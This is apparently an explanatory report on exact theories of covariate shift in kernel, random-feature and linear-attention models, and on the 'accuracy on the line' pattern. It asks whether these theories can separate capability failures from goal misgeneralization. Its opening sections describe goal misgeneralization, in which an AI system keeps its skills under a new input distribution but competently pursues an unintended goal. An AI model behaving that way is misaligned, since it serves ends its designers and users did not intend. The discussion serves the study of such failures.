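# Covariate-shift theory in solvable models and goal misgeneralization

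## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs to a machine-learning model change between training and use, but the correct output for each input stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable.) The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. The cartoons look different from the training photographs, but the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat".

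Two bodies of research deal with what happens to a model after a change of this sort, and their results take different forms. In the first, which belongs to statistics and learning theory, researchers study models simple enough for exact calculation and derive formulas for the average error on the new inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) averages the squared gap between prediction and truth over the test inputs and over the training sets the model might have received, which gives a single number.

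Goal misgeneralization is a concept from AI alignment, the field concerned with AI systems that pursue aims their designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for cases where a system keeps its skills in a new setting but applies them to the wrong goal. In capability misgeneralization, the system stops acting competently.

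Alignment researchers assess a system's skills and goals separately, while regression theorists use a single measure, average error. Average error does not distinguish a system that performs incompetently from one that competently pursues the wrong goal, since both may score equally badly.

The split would be easy to understand if every such system had a goal component, a part that represents what is to be achieved and that an engineer could change without altering the rest. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a planner like this, with one module that predicts the results of actions and another that scores those results. If the scoring module is biased, improving the prediction module can make the outcome worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong end. But *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the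 failure by behaviour alone and does not require the model to represent a goal internally. A regression model is just a list of weights, with no separate goal component. Can it still show the difference between skills that carry over and a goal that does not?

The question may not make sense for regression. Langosco and colleagues think capability failures and goal failures are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, where a model learns from inputs paired with correct outputs. They find the two easier to separate in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, because capability there roughly means understanding how the environment works and the goal roughly corresponds to the reward. The regression papers make no claims about goals, so any inference from their formulas to goals needs its own test.

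### What changes and what stays the same

Here, a distribution describes how often each possible input turns up. Training inputs come from the training distribution and later inputs from the test distribution. In-distribution error is a model's average error on fresh inputs from the training distribution, and out-of-distribution error is its average error on inputs from a different one. A joint distribution over inputs x and outputs y is the product of p(x), the distribution of inputs, and p(y | x), the distribution of outputs given an input. Under covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) traces this definition to work by Shimodaira in 2000.

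Suppose a model learns to predict house prices from data on city houses, and its owner then applies it to farmhouses. This is covariate shift if a house with given features costs the same in both places. If a new tax lowers the price of every large house, the rule connecting inputs to outputs has changed. The thesis *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) lists this second case as concept shift and distinguishes both from label shift, in which the mix of outputs changes.

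After a concept shift, a model may fail because the old answers no longer hold. Under covariate shift the right answers stay the same, and the thesis explains why models still fail. Some features of an input determine the output everywhere, while others, called proxies, agree with the intended feature in training but can differ from it later. A model that relies on a proxy does well until the two differ.

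### Ridge regression, one direction at a time

A straight-line fit picks the slope and intercept that make the squared errors as small as possible on average. With several input quantities, or features, the model has one weight for each, and its prediction is the sum of every feature times its weight. When features are many and examples few, a great many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. Ridge regression settles the matter with a penalty on large weights. It minimises

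(sum of squared errors on the training examples) + δ × (sum of squared weights),

where the number δ, the ridge, sets how heavily size counts.

How well the model learns each weight depends on how the features vary. The covariance matrix contains the variance of each feature and a measure of how much each pair rises and falls together. Floor area and number of rooms, for example, mostly grow together. It helps to replace them with two uncorrelated combinations, "overall size", which varies a lot, and "rooms for a given floor area", which varies little. These combinations are eigenmodes of the covariance matrix, and each one's eigenvalue, λ, is the variance of the training inputs along it.

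Now take three uncorrelated features of a house: floor area, garden size and ceiling height. In suitable units their variances in the training data are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and a unit of each adds the same amount to the true price, so that all three true weights equal 1. With n training examples, a weight w on a feature of variance λ leaves roughly nλ(1 − w)² of squared error and incurs a penalty of δw². The sum is smallest at

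w = λ / (λ + δ/n).

Ceiling height hardly varies, so getting its weight right reduces the error very little, yet that weight is penalized as heavily as any other. The best balance between error and penalty therefore keeps the weight near zero until there are enough examples for the reduction in error to outweigh the penalty. This is true however strongly ceiling height affects the price.

The quantity δ/n is a first approximation to the effective ridge, the penalty that remains once sample size is taken into account. A better value allows for the fact that a finite sample is a noisy picture of the distribution. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, give it as the positive number κ that solves

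n = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ,

with the sum running over all eigenmodes. On average the model then recovers a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) of the true weight on mode i. Their derivation is not rigorous, and it treats the features as if they were independent Gaussian variables, though experiments support the result. For the three house features, with δ = 1, the formula gives these fractions:

| Training examples | Effective ridge κ | Floor area (λ = 1) | Garden size (λ = 0.1) | Ceiling height (λ = 0.01) |
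|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.117 | 90% | 46% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.0102 | 99% | 91% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

The effective ridge, κ, falls as the model receives more data. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) state in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* that the model has learned the modes whose eigenvalues are well above κ and has not yet learned those well below it.

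After ten examples, the model has learned almost nothing about the value of ceiling height, but this adds only about 0.0085 to its average squared error on city houses. It would add about 0.85 on farmhouses whose ceilings varied as much as their floor areas. If ceiling height did not vary in training, its weight would stay at zero however many houses the model was trained on. Canatar and colleagues analyze a linear case of this kind, in which the target depends on directions missing from the training data and part of the error never goes away.

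A problem with three features and a thousand examples is easy. Realistic models have far more features than examples, so learning some modes well limits how well they can learn the others. Simon and colleagues prove in the eigenlearning paper that the learned fractions of all modes sum to at most the number of training examples, and to exactly that number when the ridge is zero. Raising one eigenvalue increases that mode's learned fraction and never increases any other mode's. The formula also implies that κ stays above zero when modes outnumber examples, even without a ridge penalty.

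The papers define κ differently. Canatar and colleagues use κ for the effective ridge multiplied by the number of examples. Atanasov and colleagues set their penalty per example, so their κ falls towards that penalty, rather than towards zero, as the number of examples grows.

### Kernels and random features

A feature can be a raw measurement or any function of the input, such as the square of the floor area, so a model that is linear in its features can fit complicated curves. Kernel regression is ridge regression on a fixed, possibly infinite set of features that the analyst doesn't have to write down. Instead, the analyst chooses a kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, with weights determined by ridge regression.

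The eigenmodes carry over, but each is now a function of the input. For a common bell-shaped kernel, the modes with small eigenvalues are the functions that oscillate rapidly, so the model learns smooth trends first and fine detail later. The kernel and the distribution of the training inputs together determine the modes and their eigenvalues. With the same kernel, a model trained on farmhouses would have different modes and learn them in a different order.

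In *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021) study a neural network with one hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random and stay fixed, and a fixed nonlinear function turns each of that layer's outputs into a feature. Only the final layer is trained, by ridge regression. As the number of random features grows, the model approaches kernel regression with a specific kernel. The model appeals to theorists because they can vary its size by changing the number of features. To study covariate shift, Tripuraneni and colleagues draw the training inputs with one covariance matrix and the test inputs with another.

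### Why theorists use these models, and what they leave out

Kernel regression is useful for studying neural networks because the two are closely related when the networks are very wide, meaning that each layer has many units. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that a kernel describes how a network's predictions change under gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts all the weights in small steps that reduce the error. In an ordinary network this kernel changes during training, but in the limit of infinite width, with suitably scaled weights, it stays constant. Each hidden unit then changes by a vanishing amount, but together these changes are enough to fit the data, and the network behaves as a linear model whose features were fixed before training began. When the network is fully trained on squared error, its predictions, averaged over the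 random starting weights, are the same as those of kernel regression with a vanishing ridge. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proves the match for networks that are wide enough but still finite.

Eigenvalues also govern the speed of training here, because the error along a mode with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is training time. Jacot and colleagues estimated the three largest eigenvalues for a batch of 512 handwritten digits at 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first mode is close to a constant, so a wide network would learn the overall level of the output about forty times faster than anything that distinguishes one digit from another. They also trained networks of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer towards a target that differed from the starting function only along the second mode. Wider networks followed the predicted path more closely.

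This carries over to practical networks to varying degrees. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call training "lazy" when the internal features stay fixed and "rich" when they change. Width alone does not determine which occurs. In a small example with 200 hidden units, multiplying the output by 30 gave lazy training, while multiplying it by 0.1 made the hidden weights grow and align with the directions that mattered for the task. They cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is close to lazy. But they also consider the kernel picture's lack of feature learning a serious defect, which often makes it overestimate how much data a network needs. Canatar and colleagues acknowledge that their own theory applies to neural networks only in the kernel regime.

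The regression formulas also omit any effect of the model's predictions on the test distribution, which is given in advance. Deployed models often alter the distribution of their inputs. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) studies people who change their features in response to a model used to make decisions about them, so the new input distribution depends on the model. This can still be covariate shift in the strict sense, as long as the correct output for each input stays the same. An agent moving through an environment is a more extreme case, because each step helps determine what it observes next. Shah and colleagues include shifts caused by an agent's own behaviour among the causes of goal misgeneralization.

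## What exact theory says about error when inputs change

The kernel-regression formula of Canatar and colleagues predicts the average squared error on the test inputs for any kernel and any pair of training and test distributions. It allows for random noise of variance ε² in the n training outputs.

### The kernel formula, step by step

Write eigenmode i as a function φᵢ(x), scaled so that its square averages 1 over the training inputs. The target is then a list of coefficients aᵢ, one per mode. On average over training sets, the model learns a shrunken copy of it:

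average learned function = Σ [nλᵢ/(nλᵢ + κ)] · aᵢφᵢ(x).

(Canatar and colleagues write P for n and ηᵢ for λᵢ.) Their κ is the effective ridge multiplied by n, and it solves

κ = δ + κ Σ λᵢ/(nλᵢ + κ).

The unknown appears on both sides of the equation, so most cases require a numerical solution. The last term is the amount the modes add to the penalty δ.

What the model learns depends only on the training data, so the test distribution appears in neither equation. It enters the theory through the overlap matrix O, whose entry Oᵢⱼ is the average of φᵢ(x)φⱼ(x) over the test inputs. Without a shift, O is the identity matrix. A diagonal entry of 100 means the mode's average square is 100 times as large in the test data as in training. A nonzero off-diagonal entry means two modes that were uncorrelated in training are correlated in the test data.

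Let bᵢ = aᵢκ/(nλᵢ + κ) be the part of mode i that the average learned function misses. The formula then has three terms:

out-of-distribution error = in-distribution error + ε²(γ′ − γ)/(1 − γ) + bᵀO′b.

Here γ is the sum of the squared learned fractions divided by n, and γ′ is the same sum with each mode weighted by its diagonal entry in O. The middle term is how much the shift changes the error from noise in the training outputs. The last term is how much the shift changes the error from the unlearned part of the target and from the random choice of training examples. The matrix in that term, O′, is O minus (1 − γ′)/(1 − γ) times the identity. O′ can have negative eigenvalues, so a shift can reduce the error.

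Rearranging the terms makes them easier to read:

out-of-distribution error = bᵀOb + [γ′/(1 − γ)] · (Σbᵢ² + ε²).

The first part is the squared error of the average learned function on the test inputs. The second is how much the functions learned from individual training sets vary around that average. The farmhouses differ from the city houses only in the variance of ceiling height, which is 1 instead of 0.01. For the house-price model with three features, trained on ten noiseless examples from the city, the two parts are as follows.

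| Contribution to squared error | City houses | Farmhouses |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area, unlearned part | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Garden size, unlearned part | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| Ceiling height, unlearned part | 0.008 | 0.848 |
| Scatter between training sets | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Total | 0.054 | 0.897 |

The error grows about seventeenfold, almost entirely because of ceiling height. If farmhouses with large floors also tend to have high ceilings, with a correlation of 0.5, the error rises by another 0.096, because the model gives too little weight to both features and its mistakes add up on the same houses. A correlation of −0.5 would instead lower the error by 0.096.

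### How far the formula has been tested

Canatar and colleagues derive the result with the replica method, which comes from the physics of disordered materials. They need the average of a logarithm over all possible training sets, which is too hard to compute directly. Instead, they use an average over several identical copies of the system, work out the answer for whole numbers of copies, and then let the number of copies shrink to zero, assuming the answer also holds for fractions. They call this non-rigorous, and they also treat a weighted sum of many features as a Gaussian variable, so the case for the formula relies heavily on simulation.

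Their main experiment used 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines from the MNIST dataset, with target outputs of −1 and 1. The researchers kept the training distribution fixed and changed the probability of each image in the test distribution. Because the formula is differentiable, they could use gradient descent to find a helpful test distribution, with low predicted error, and gradient ascent to find a harmful one, with high predicted error. Images that were common in the helpful distribution were rare in the harmful one, and vice versa. They then trained a network of depth 3 with 2,000 units per layer, and ran regression with the matching kernel, over 35 random trials. The measured errors closely followed the predicted curves for the helpful, harmful and unshifted distributions.

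This test is demanding in that the researchers chose the distributions for their extreme effects. But every test image could also have appeared in training, so the experiment changes only how often each image appears.

The same procedure can improve the training data for a fixed test distribution. With 30 training examples, the best training distribution favoured digits close to the centre of their class, and it beat sampling from the test distribution. With more examples, that choice could do worse than sampling from the test distribution. A linear example has a similar trade-off. The inputs had 120 dimensions, and the target depended strongly on 40 of them and weakly on 20 more. With fewer than 60 examples, training inputs that varied only along the 40 strong dimensions gave a lower error than inputs that varied along all 60, but leaving out the other 20 caused an error that more examples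 of the same kind could not remove.

### Which shifts are hard

The kernel formula requires the whole target function and the whole overlap matrix. Tripuraneni and colleagues look for a simpler way to tell, from the two input distributions alone, whether a shift will increase error. They assume Gaussian inputs and a target that is a random linear function with no preferred direction. The numbers of examples, input dimensions and random features all grow without limit, in fixed proportions. Random-feature regression can learn only linear functions in this limit, so assuming a linear target is less restrictive than it seems.

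With a random target, the off-diagonal overlaps average out, leaving only the overlap coefficients rᵢ. Each rᵢ is the variance of the test inputs along the i-th training eigenmode. For linear features, rᵢ/λᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of Canatar and colleagues' matrix.

Ordinary linear regression shows what these ratios do. With d inputs, more than d + 1 training examples and no ridge, the expected error is

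ε² · d/(n − d − 1) · (mean of rᵢ/λᵢ).

With 100 inputs and 201 examples, the middle factor is 1, so the error is the noise variance times the mean ratio. Tripuraneni and colleagues use a two-level family of shifts with a parameter α. For α = 2, a third of the directions have training variance 2 and the other two thirds have variance 0.5. The test variance in each direction is the training variance raised to a power θ, the shift power, then rescaled so that the test variances average 1 over all directions.

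| Shift power θ | Test variance, strong directions | Test variance, weak directions | Mean of r/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 (no shift) | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.83 |

Every row has the same total test-input variance, distributed differently across directions. Shifting variance towards strong directions, those that varied a lot in training, cuts the error by a third, while reversing the strong and weak directions raises it by 83%. However extreme the power, the mean ratio stays between 0.5 and 2. It approaches 0.5 when all the test variance lies in strong directions and 2 when it all lies in weak ones.

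All of this error comes from noise in the training outputs. Without noise, a regression with more examples than input dimensions recovers a linear target exactly, so its error stays at zero however the inputs change. With noise, the weight estimates are least precise in the directions where the training inputs vary least, and a hard shift puts more of the test variance in those directions.

Under the general definition, one shift is easier than another from the same training distribution if the ratio of its overlap coefficients to the other's never falls as λ increases and its total test variance is no larger. A shift is hard if it is harder than no shift. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that a harder shift never gives random-feature regression a lower error, provided that training and test inputs have the same overall scale and the label noise is not too large.

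This is only a partial order, and a demanding one, because all the directions have to agree. In one example, the training variances are 0.6, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04, and the test distributions assign the same four values in a different order. Some pairs of these shifts cannot be ranked, and which shift in such a pair causes more error can depend on the number of random features or on the nonlinear function that produces them.

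### Why extra features make the model more robust

Tripuraneni and colleagues also prove that larger models lose less under a hard shift. Their formula shows where the benefit comes from. Suppose the ridge is zero and the number of random features, N, exceeds the number of examples, n. The size of the model then enters the error only through the factor n/(N − n), which multiplies a quantity that is larger for harder shifts. With twice as many features as examples the factor is 1, and with eleven times as many it is 0.1. (Because only this factor changes as features are added, the two errors are also linearly related.)

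The factor measures how much error a finite random sample of features adds to the error of the limiting kernel. More features remove that excess on both distributions, which narrows the gap between the two errors, but they don't reduce the error of the kernel itself. For a hard shift, the gap therefore generally shrinks to some value above zero. A very wide model will still misjudge how ceiling height affects price if ceiling height hardly varied among the houses in its training data.

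Simulations with 512 input dimensions agreed well with the predictions. In the limit of very many features, and with equal input scales, the best ridge penalty is the same for every shift, so an engineer could tune it on the training distribution alone. This can fail in smaller models, where tuning the penalty on training data left a peak in the out-of-distribution error for hard shifts. Tuning it on the test distribution removed the peak.

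Few papers address this question for random-feature models. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), which studies these models for financial forecasting, identifies only two earlier articles on how random-feature ridge regression performs out of distribution. An appendix to *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) also gives exact formulas for the error under covariate shift, both during training and at the end.

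### Shifts that help a model which has fitted the noise

When inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, a linear model can match every noisy training output exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the exact fit with the smallest weights. Under some conditions, its error on new data is still close to the best possible, which theorists call benign overfitting. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) gives finite-sample bounds on this interpolator's error when the input distribution changes, whereas Tripuraneni and colleagues let every dimension go to infinity.

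They assume that the training and test distributions share the same eigenmodes, and they divide these into k strong "signal" directions and a long tail of weak ones. Suppose the shift multiplies the variance of the signal directions by α and that of the tail by β. Up to constant factors, the error due to noise changes from

k/n + n/R to αk/n + βn/R,

where R measures how many tail directions there are and how evenly they share their variance. The tail matters less when it is longer, because the fitted noise then spreads thinly over many directions.

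One of their simulations used 60 examples and 10 signal directions, with a shift that doubled the signal variance and cut the tail variance to a tenth. With 110 input dimensions, R is 100 and the shift lowers the expression from about 0.77 to 0.39, so it helps. With 1,010 dimensions, R is 1,000 and the same shift raises the expression from about 0.23 to 0.34, so it hurts. The simulation also showed the shift changing from helpful to harmful as dimensions increased. The shift raises the total variance of the test inputs in both cases, so total variance alone doesn't determine whether a shift hurts.

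Blurring the test images made linear interpolators more accurate on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs, because it removes variance. Adding pixel noise made them less accurate because it puts variance into the tail of the spectrum. Neither experiment met the assumption that training and test inputs share eigenmodes.

For neural networks the results were mixed. Three-layer networks trained on synthetic data followed the predictions when the input had more dimensions than there were training examples. With fewer dimensions than examples, which Mallinar and colleagues consider usual in deep learning, both kinds of shift hurt, though the kind predicted to help hurt less. Network width made no difference in either case. This seems to conflict with the benefit of extra random features, but training adjusts all the layers in these networks, and the paper did not test the effect of width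 in a model whose features stay frozen.

### Guarantees that hold for every target

An exact formula applies to one target, or to an average over random targets. Statisticians more often want a bound that covers every target in some class. They usually get it by limiting the density ratio, which is an input's probability density under the test distribution divided by its density under the training distribution.

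Feng and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for kernel methods. If the ratio never exceeds some constant, ordinary kernel ridge regression achieves the best possible worst-case rate, up to a logarithmic factor, with no correction for the shift. If only the average square of the ratio is bounded, the ordinary fit is no longer optimal. Weighting each training example by its density ratio, with a cap on the largest weights, corrects this. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives upper and lower worst-case bounds for regression without a fixed parametric form, and covers training sets that mix examples from both distributions.

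In the farmhouse example, suppose ceiling heights are Gaussian, with variance 0.01 in the city and 1 in the country. The density ratio then has no upper limit, and its average square is infinite, as it is whenever the test variance is at least twice the training variance. Neither of Feng and colleagues' conditions holds, but the kernel formula still gives 0.897 because it uses the fact that price is linear in height.

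### When the rule changes as well

Some papers with exact results use the term "covariate shift" for shifts that also change the correct outputs. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (Li and Sonthalia, 2026) studies inputs with one dominant direction, the spike, plus noise of equal strength in all directions. The target can depend on the spike and the noise with different coefficients, and the shift is a change in these coefficients between training and test. In the stricter vocabulary, this is concept shift.

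Even with no shift, aligning the target with the spike can either lower or raise the error. Let c be the ratio of dimensions to training examples, and suppose the spike's variance is c times that of the noise in any one direction. Alignment then lowers the error when c is between 1 and 3 and raises it when c is above 3. Similar reversals occurred in three-layer networks, including some trained on MNIST images with an artificial spike.

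If the rule changes so that the target depends on the spike differently in training and test, and the spike's variance grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, the error tends to infinity for every value of c except possibly 1. This happens because a wrong coefficient adds its squared error times the variance along that direction, and here the variance grows without limit. A direction that varied strongly in training is the safest one for test inputs to vary along under strict covariate shift, because the model has learned it best, but it can contribute the most error if the rule changes.

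*Is sophistication a panacea?* argues that changes in the rule deserve at least as much study as changes in the inputs. It cites evidence that rule changes may be the more common problem in tabular data, where missing variables and hidden confounders can alter the relation between the recorded inputs and the output.

### Models that learn from examples in their prompt

Theorists have recently extended exact analysis to a simple form of in-context learning, in which a model infers a rule from example pairs in its prompt without changing its weights. Language models do this with attention, which combines information from different positions in the prompt. Theorists study linear attention, a simplified version that they can solve.

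In the basic set-up, each prompt contains pairs (x, y) with y = w·x plus noise, then a final x whose output the model must predict. The vector w defines the task and differs from prompt to prompt. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a closed formula for the expected squared error when the covariance of the inputs changes at test time. The new covariance appears up to the third power, whereas in ordinary linear regression the error is proportional to it. The difference arises because the shift affects the example inputs, which the model uses to infer w, as well as the final x.

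In one dimension, with training variance 1 and a very long noiseless prompt, the error reduces to s(1 − s)², where s is the test variance. The error is 0 at s = 1, 2 at s = 2 and 12 at s = 3. The model has learned a procedure that assumes the training variance, so when the input variance doubles, it estimates twice the true slope, even though the prompt contains enough information to get it right. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) credits earlier work with showing that linear transformers stay close to the best possible inference under distribution shift. The one-dimensional case shows that this can't hold for every change in the inputs. The same paper analyzes attention temperature, which controls how sharply attention concentrates, as a way to make such models more robust.

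Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, keep the inputs the same and change the distribution of tasks. The part of the error that depends on the match between pretraining and test tasks is the covariance of the test tasks multiplied, direction by direction, by a matrix that measures how poorly pretraining prepared the model for each direction. This matrix is largest in the directions where the pretraining tasks varied least. They prove this ordering when pretraining data are plentiful and conjecture it otherwise.

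The result has a structure close to that of the regression formulas, and some of its surprising consequences are similar too. The error is lowest when every test task lies along the strongest pretraining direction, lower than when the test tasks follow the pretraining distribution. More varied pretraining tasks can raise the error if the test tasks are poorly matched to them. When there are few distinct pretraining tasks, concentrating them in fewer directions than the test tasks occupy can lower the error.

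Letey and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and ranked test distributions by its error. Their measure reproduced the ranking with a rank correlation of 0.99, but a much cruder measure, which corresponds to the mean of r/λ in linear regression, reached 0.96. The experiment is therefore good evidence that mismatch along weakly trained directions drives the error in a small nonlinear model, but weaker evidence for the finer details of the exact formula.

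*What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear attention learns only the linear part of a nonlinear rule, while the rest acts as additional noise. The exact results also do not cover feature learning. For two-layer networks, *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* (2026) expresses an update to the first layer as a distribution shift applied to the original kernel. This describes how the features change but does not yet predict the error on a new test distribution.

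### What the formulas calculate

The exact formulas give an expected squared error, measured against a target the analyst fixes in advance. For a model with several outputs, Canatar and colleagues sum the errors across outputs. The intermediate coefficients bᵢ show which parts of the target the average learned function misses, and by how much. The overlap matrix then combines them into a total.

Different kinds of failure can produce the same total error. A model that predicted the correct price of every farmhouse plus random noise of variance 0.897 would have the same error as the model trained on city houses. Only the city-trained model makes a consistent mistake, which a buyer could predict from ceiling height. To tell the two models apart, we need the learned coefficients or the individual predictions as well as the error.

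## Accuracy on the line: when performance on new data follows performance on old

The regression formulas require the target function and both input distributions, which nobody knows for photographs or satellite images. Even so, researchers can often predict a model's performance on new data from its performance on old data. Across many models, out-of-distribution accuracy is close to a linear function of in-distribution accuracy once both are on a suitable scale. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, is the best evidence that performance after a shift follows from performance before it.

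### Three thousand models on a few lines

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and ran 100,000 evaluations of them and their training checkpoints. They plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on the training distribution on one axis and on a shifted distribution on the other.

Both axes use the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the standard bell curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3, so an increase from 97.7% to 99.9% covers the same distance as an increase from 50% to 84%. The trends are much straighter on this scale than on the ordinary one. The table gives R², the share of the variation in one rescaled accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

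| Training distribution | Shifted distribution | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10.1, a new test set collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet, a larger photograph collection | ImageNet-V2, also collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
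| Computer-rendered objects | The same objects with altered lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |

On CIFAR-10, models as different as nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression, kernel machines and deep networks lay on the same line. Changing a network's size or regularization, stopping its training early, or training it on anywhere from 1% to 80% of the data moved it along the line but not off it. The kernel machines matter most for this report's question because they are closely related to the solvable models, and here they behaved like the networks that the theory is meant to explain.

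Most models lose accuracy on the new data, and the better ones usually lose less, so the lines don't follow the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal. Tripuraneni and colleagues cite an earlier finding that each percentage point gained on CIFAR-10 tends to come with a gain of 1.7 points on CIFAR-10.1. Older theory does not explain this pattern, because it bounds the gap between the two accuracies by a distance between the two distributions. Such a bound can guarantee a predictable result only when the accuracies are nearly equal, but in these experiments accuracy on the new data is predictable even though the two are far apart.

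Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for shifts like the one from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, the line predicts out-of-distribution accuracy to within one percentage point for any model trained in the usual way on the training distribution alone. If so, an engineer can pick the best model for the new data by picking the best one on the old data. A training method would count as adding robustness only if it put models above the line, since any method that raises accuracy on the old data also moves them up along it.

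### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues also prove that a line must appear in a simple Gaussian model. There are two equally common classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. Inputs have d dimensions and scatter around the point yμ with variance σ² in every direction. A linear classifier with weight vector θ predicts the sign of θ·x. On the probit scale its accuracy is

θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖),

which is the distance from a class centre to the decision boundary, measured in standard deviations.

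The shift changes the centre from μ to αμ + βΔ and the standard deviation from σ to γσ, where Δ is a vector of length 1 pointing in a random direction. Substituting the new values gives

probit of new accuracy = (α/γ) × (probit of old accuracy) + (β/γσ) × cos(θ, Δ).

The first term is a line of slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second is the deviation from it, which depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. In high dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d. With probability at least 1 − p, the deviation is at most (β/γσ)√(2 log(2/p)/d).

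In the simulation, α was 0.7, β was 0.5, γ was 1 and d was 100,000. These values give a slope of 0.7, so a classifier with 95% accuracy on the old data should have 87.5% on the new. The cosine is about 0.003, too small to matter. Nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the same line, although the theorem covers only linear classifiers.

The relationship between old and new accuracy depends on Δ being independent of θ. If σ = 1 and the shift points directly against one classifier's weights (a cosine of −1), that classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 74%, regardless of the number of dimensions. Another classifier that also starts at 95%, but whose weights are perpendicular to the shift, falls only to 87.5%. An adversary who knows the models could choose such a shift, but it could also arise if the new environment happened to change the feature that a model had come to depend on.

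The theorem is not strictly about covariate shift, because moving the class centres generally also changes the probability of each label given an input. The best classifier for the new data leans slightly towards Δ.

### An exact line for random features

For random-feature regression under true covariate shift, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove a linear relation between the errors themselves, with no rescaling and no leftover scatter. It holds when the ridge is zero and random features outnumber training examples. Model size then enters each error only through the earlier factor n/(N − n), here written t, so the two errors have the form

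in-distribution error = A + tB, out-of-distribution error = A′ + tB′.

A and A′ are the errors of the limiting kernel. Eliminating t leaves a straight line:

out-of-distribution error = A′ + (B′/B) × (in-distribution error − A).

When training and test inputs have the same overall scale, the slope B′/B can be rewritten with the effective ridge κ as

slope = [ω + mean of rᵢκ/(λᵢ + κ)] / [ω + mean of λᵢκ/(λᵢ + κ)].

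Here λᵢ and rᵢ are the training and test variances along the i-th training eigenmode, and κ/(λᵢ + κ) is the fraction of that mode the model has not learned. The constant ω comes from the nonlinear function that produces the features, and it acts like a built-in ridge. The constant κ solves the eigenlearning equation given earlier, with δ replaced by ω times the number of input dimensions. The slope is therefore large when the test inputs vary most along poorly learned modes. It is at least 1 for a hard shift, at most 1 for an easy one, and never negative.

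Take the two-level family of shifts from before, in which a third of the directions have training variance 2 and the rest have 0.5. Suppose that there are twice as many examples as input dimensions, that the label noise has variance 0.01, and that the features come from the common function that sets negative values to zero, for which ω is about 0.36. If the shift reverses the strong and weak directions (shift power −1), the slope is 1.23 and the formulas give these errors:

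| Random features per training example | In-distribution error | Out-of-distribution error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.414 |
| 11 | 0.098 | 0.178 |
| No limit | 0.077 | 0.151 |

The slope is 1.14 if the test inputs vary equally in all directions and 0.91 for the easy shift of power 2. Tripuraneni and colleagues compare such slopes with published results for ImageNet classifiers. In those results, the slope was above 1 for greyscale versions of the images and below 1 for images on which human annotators strongly agreed, as the theory would suggest.

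The relation is still nearly linear with a small ridge penalty, but it is strongly curved when there are fewer features than examples, even without a penalty. Very small models predict little better than chance, and chance predictions are about equally bad on both distributions.

The result covers only what happens as a model gets wider while the data stay the same. More data lower κ, which generally changes the slope, so under the theory each training-set size has a different line. But in the experiments of Miller and colleagues, networks trained on different fractions of CIFAR-10 fell on the same line. The theory also assumes a random linear target and training inputs that vary in every direction, so it excludes test inputs that vary in a direction in which the training inputs did not. Tripuraneni and colleagues conclude that the linear trend probably has more to do with high-dimensional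 data than with deep learning as such. Their model shows that a line can arise without deep learning, but whether high dimension also explains the lines found in experiments with photographs remains open.

### Where the points scatter

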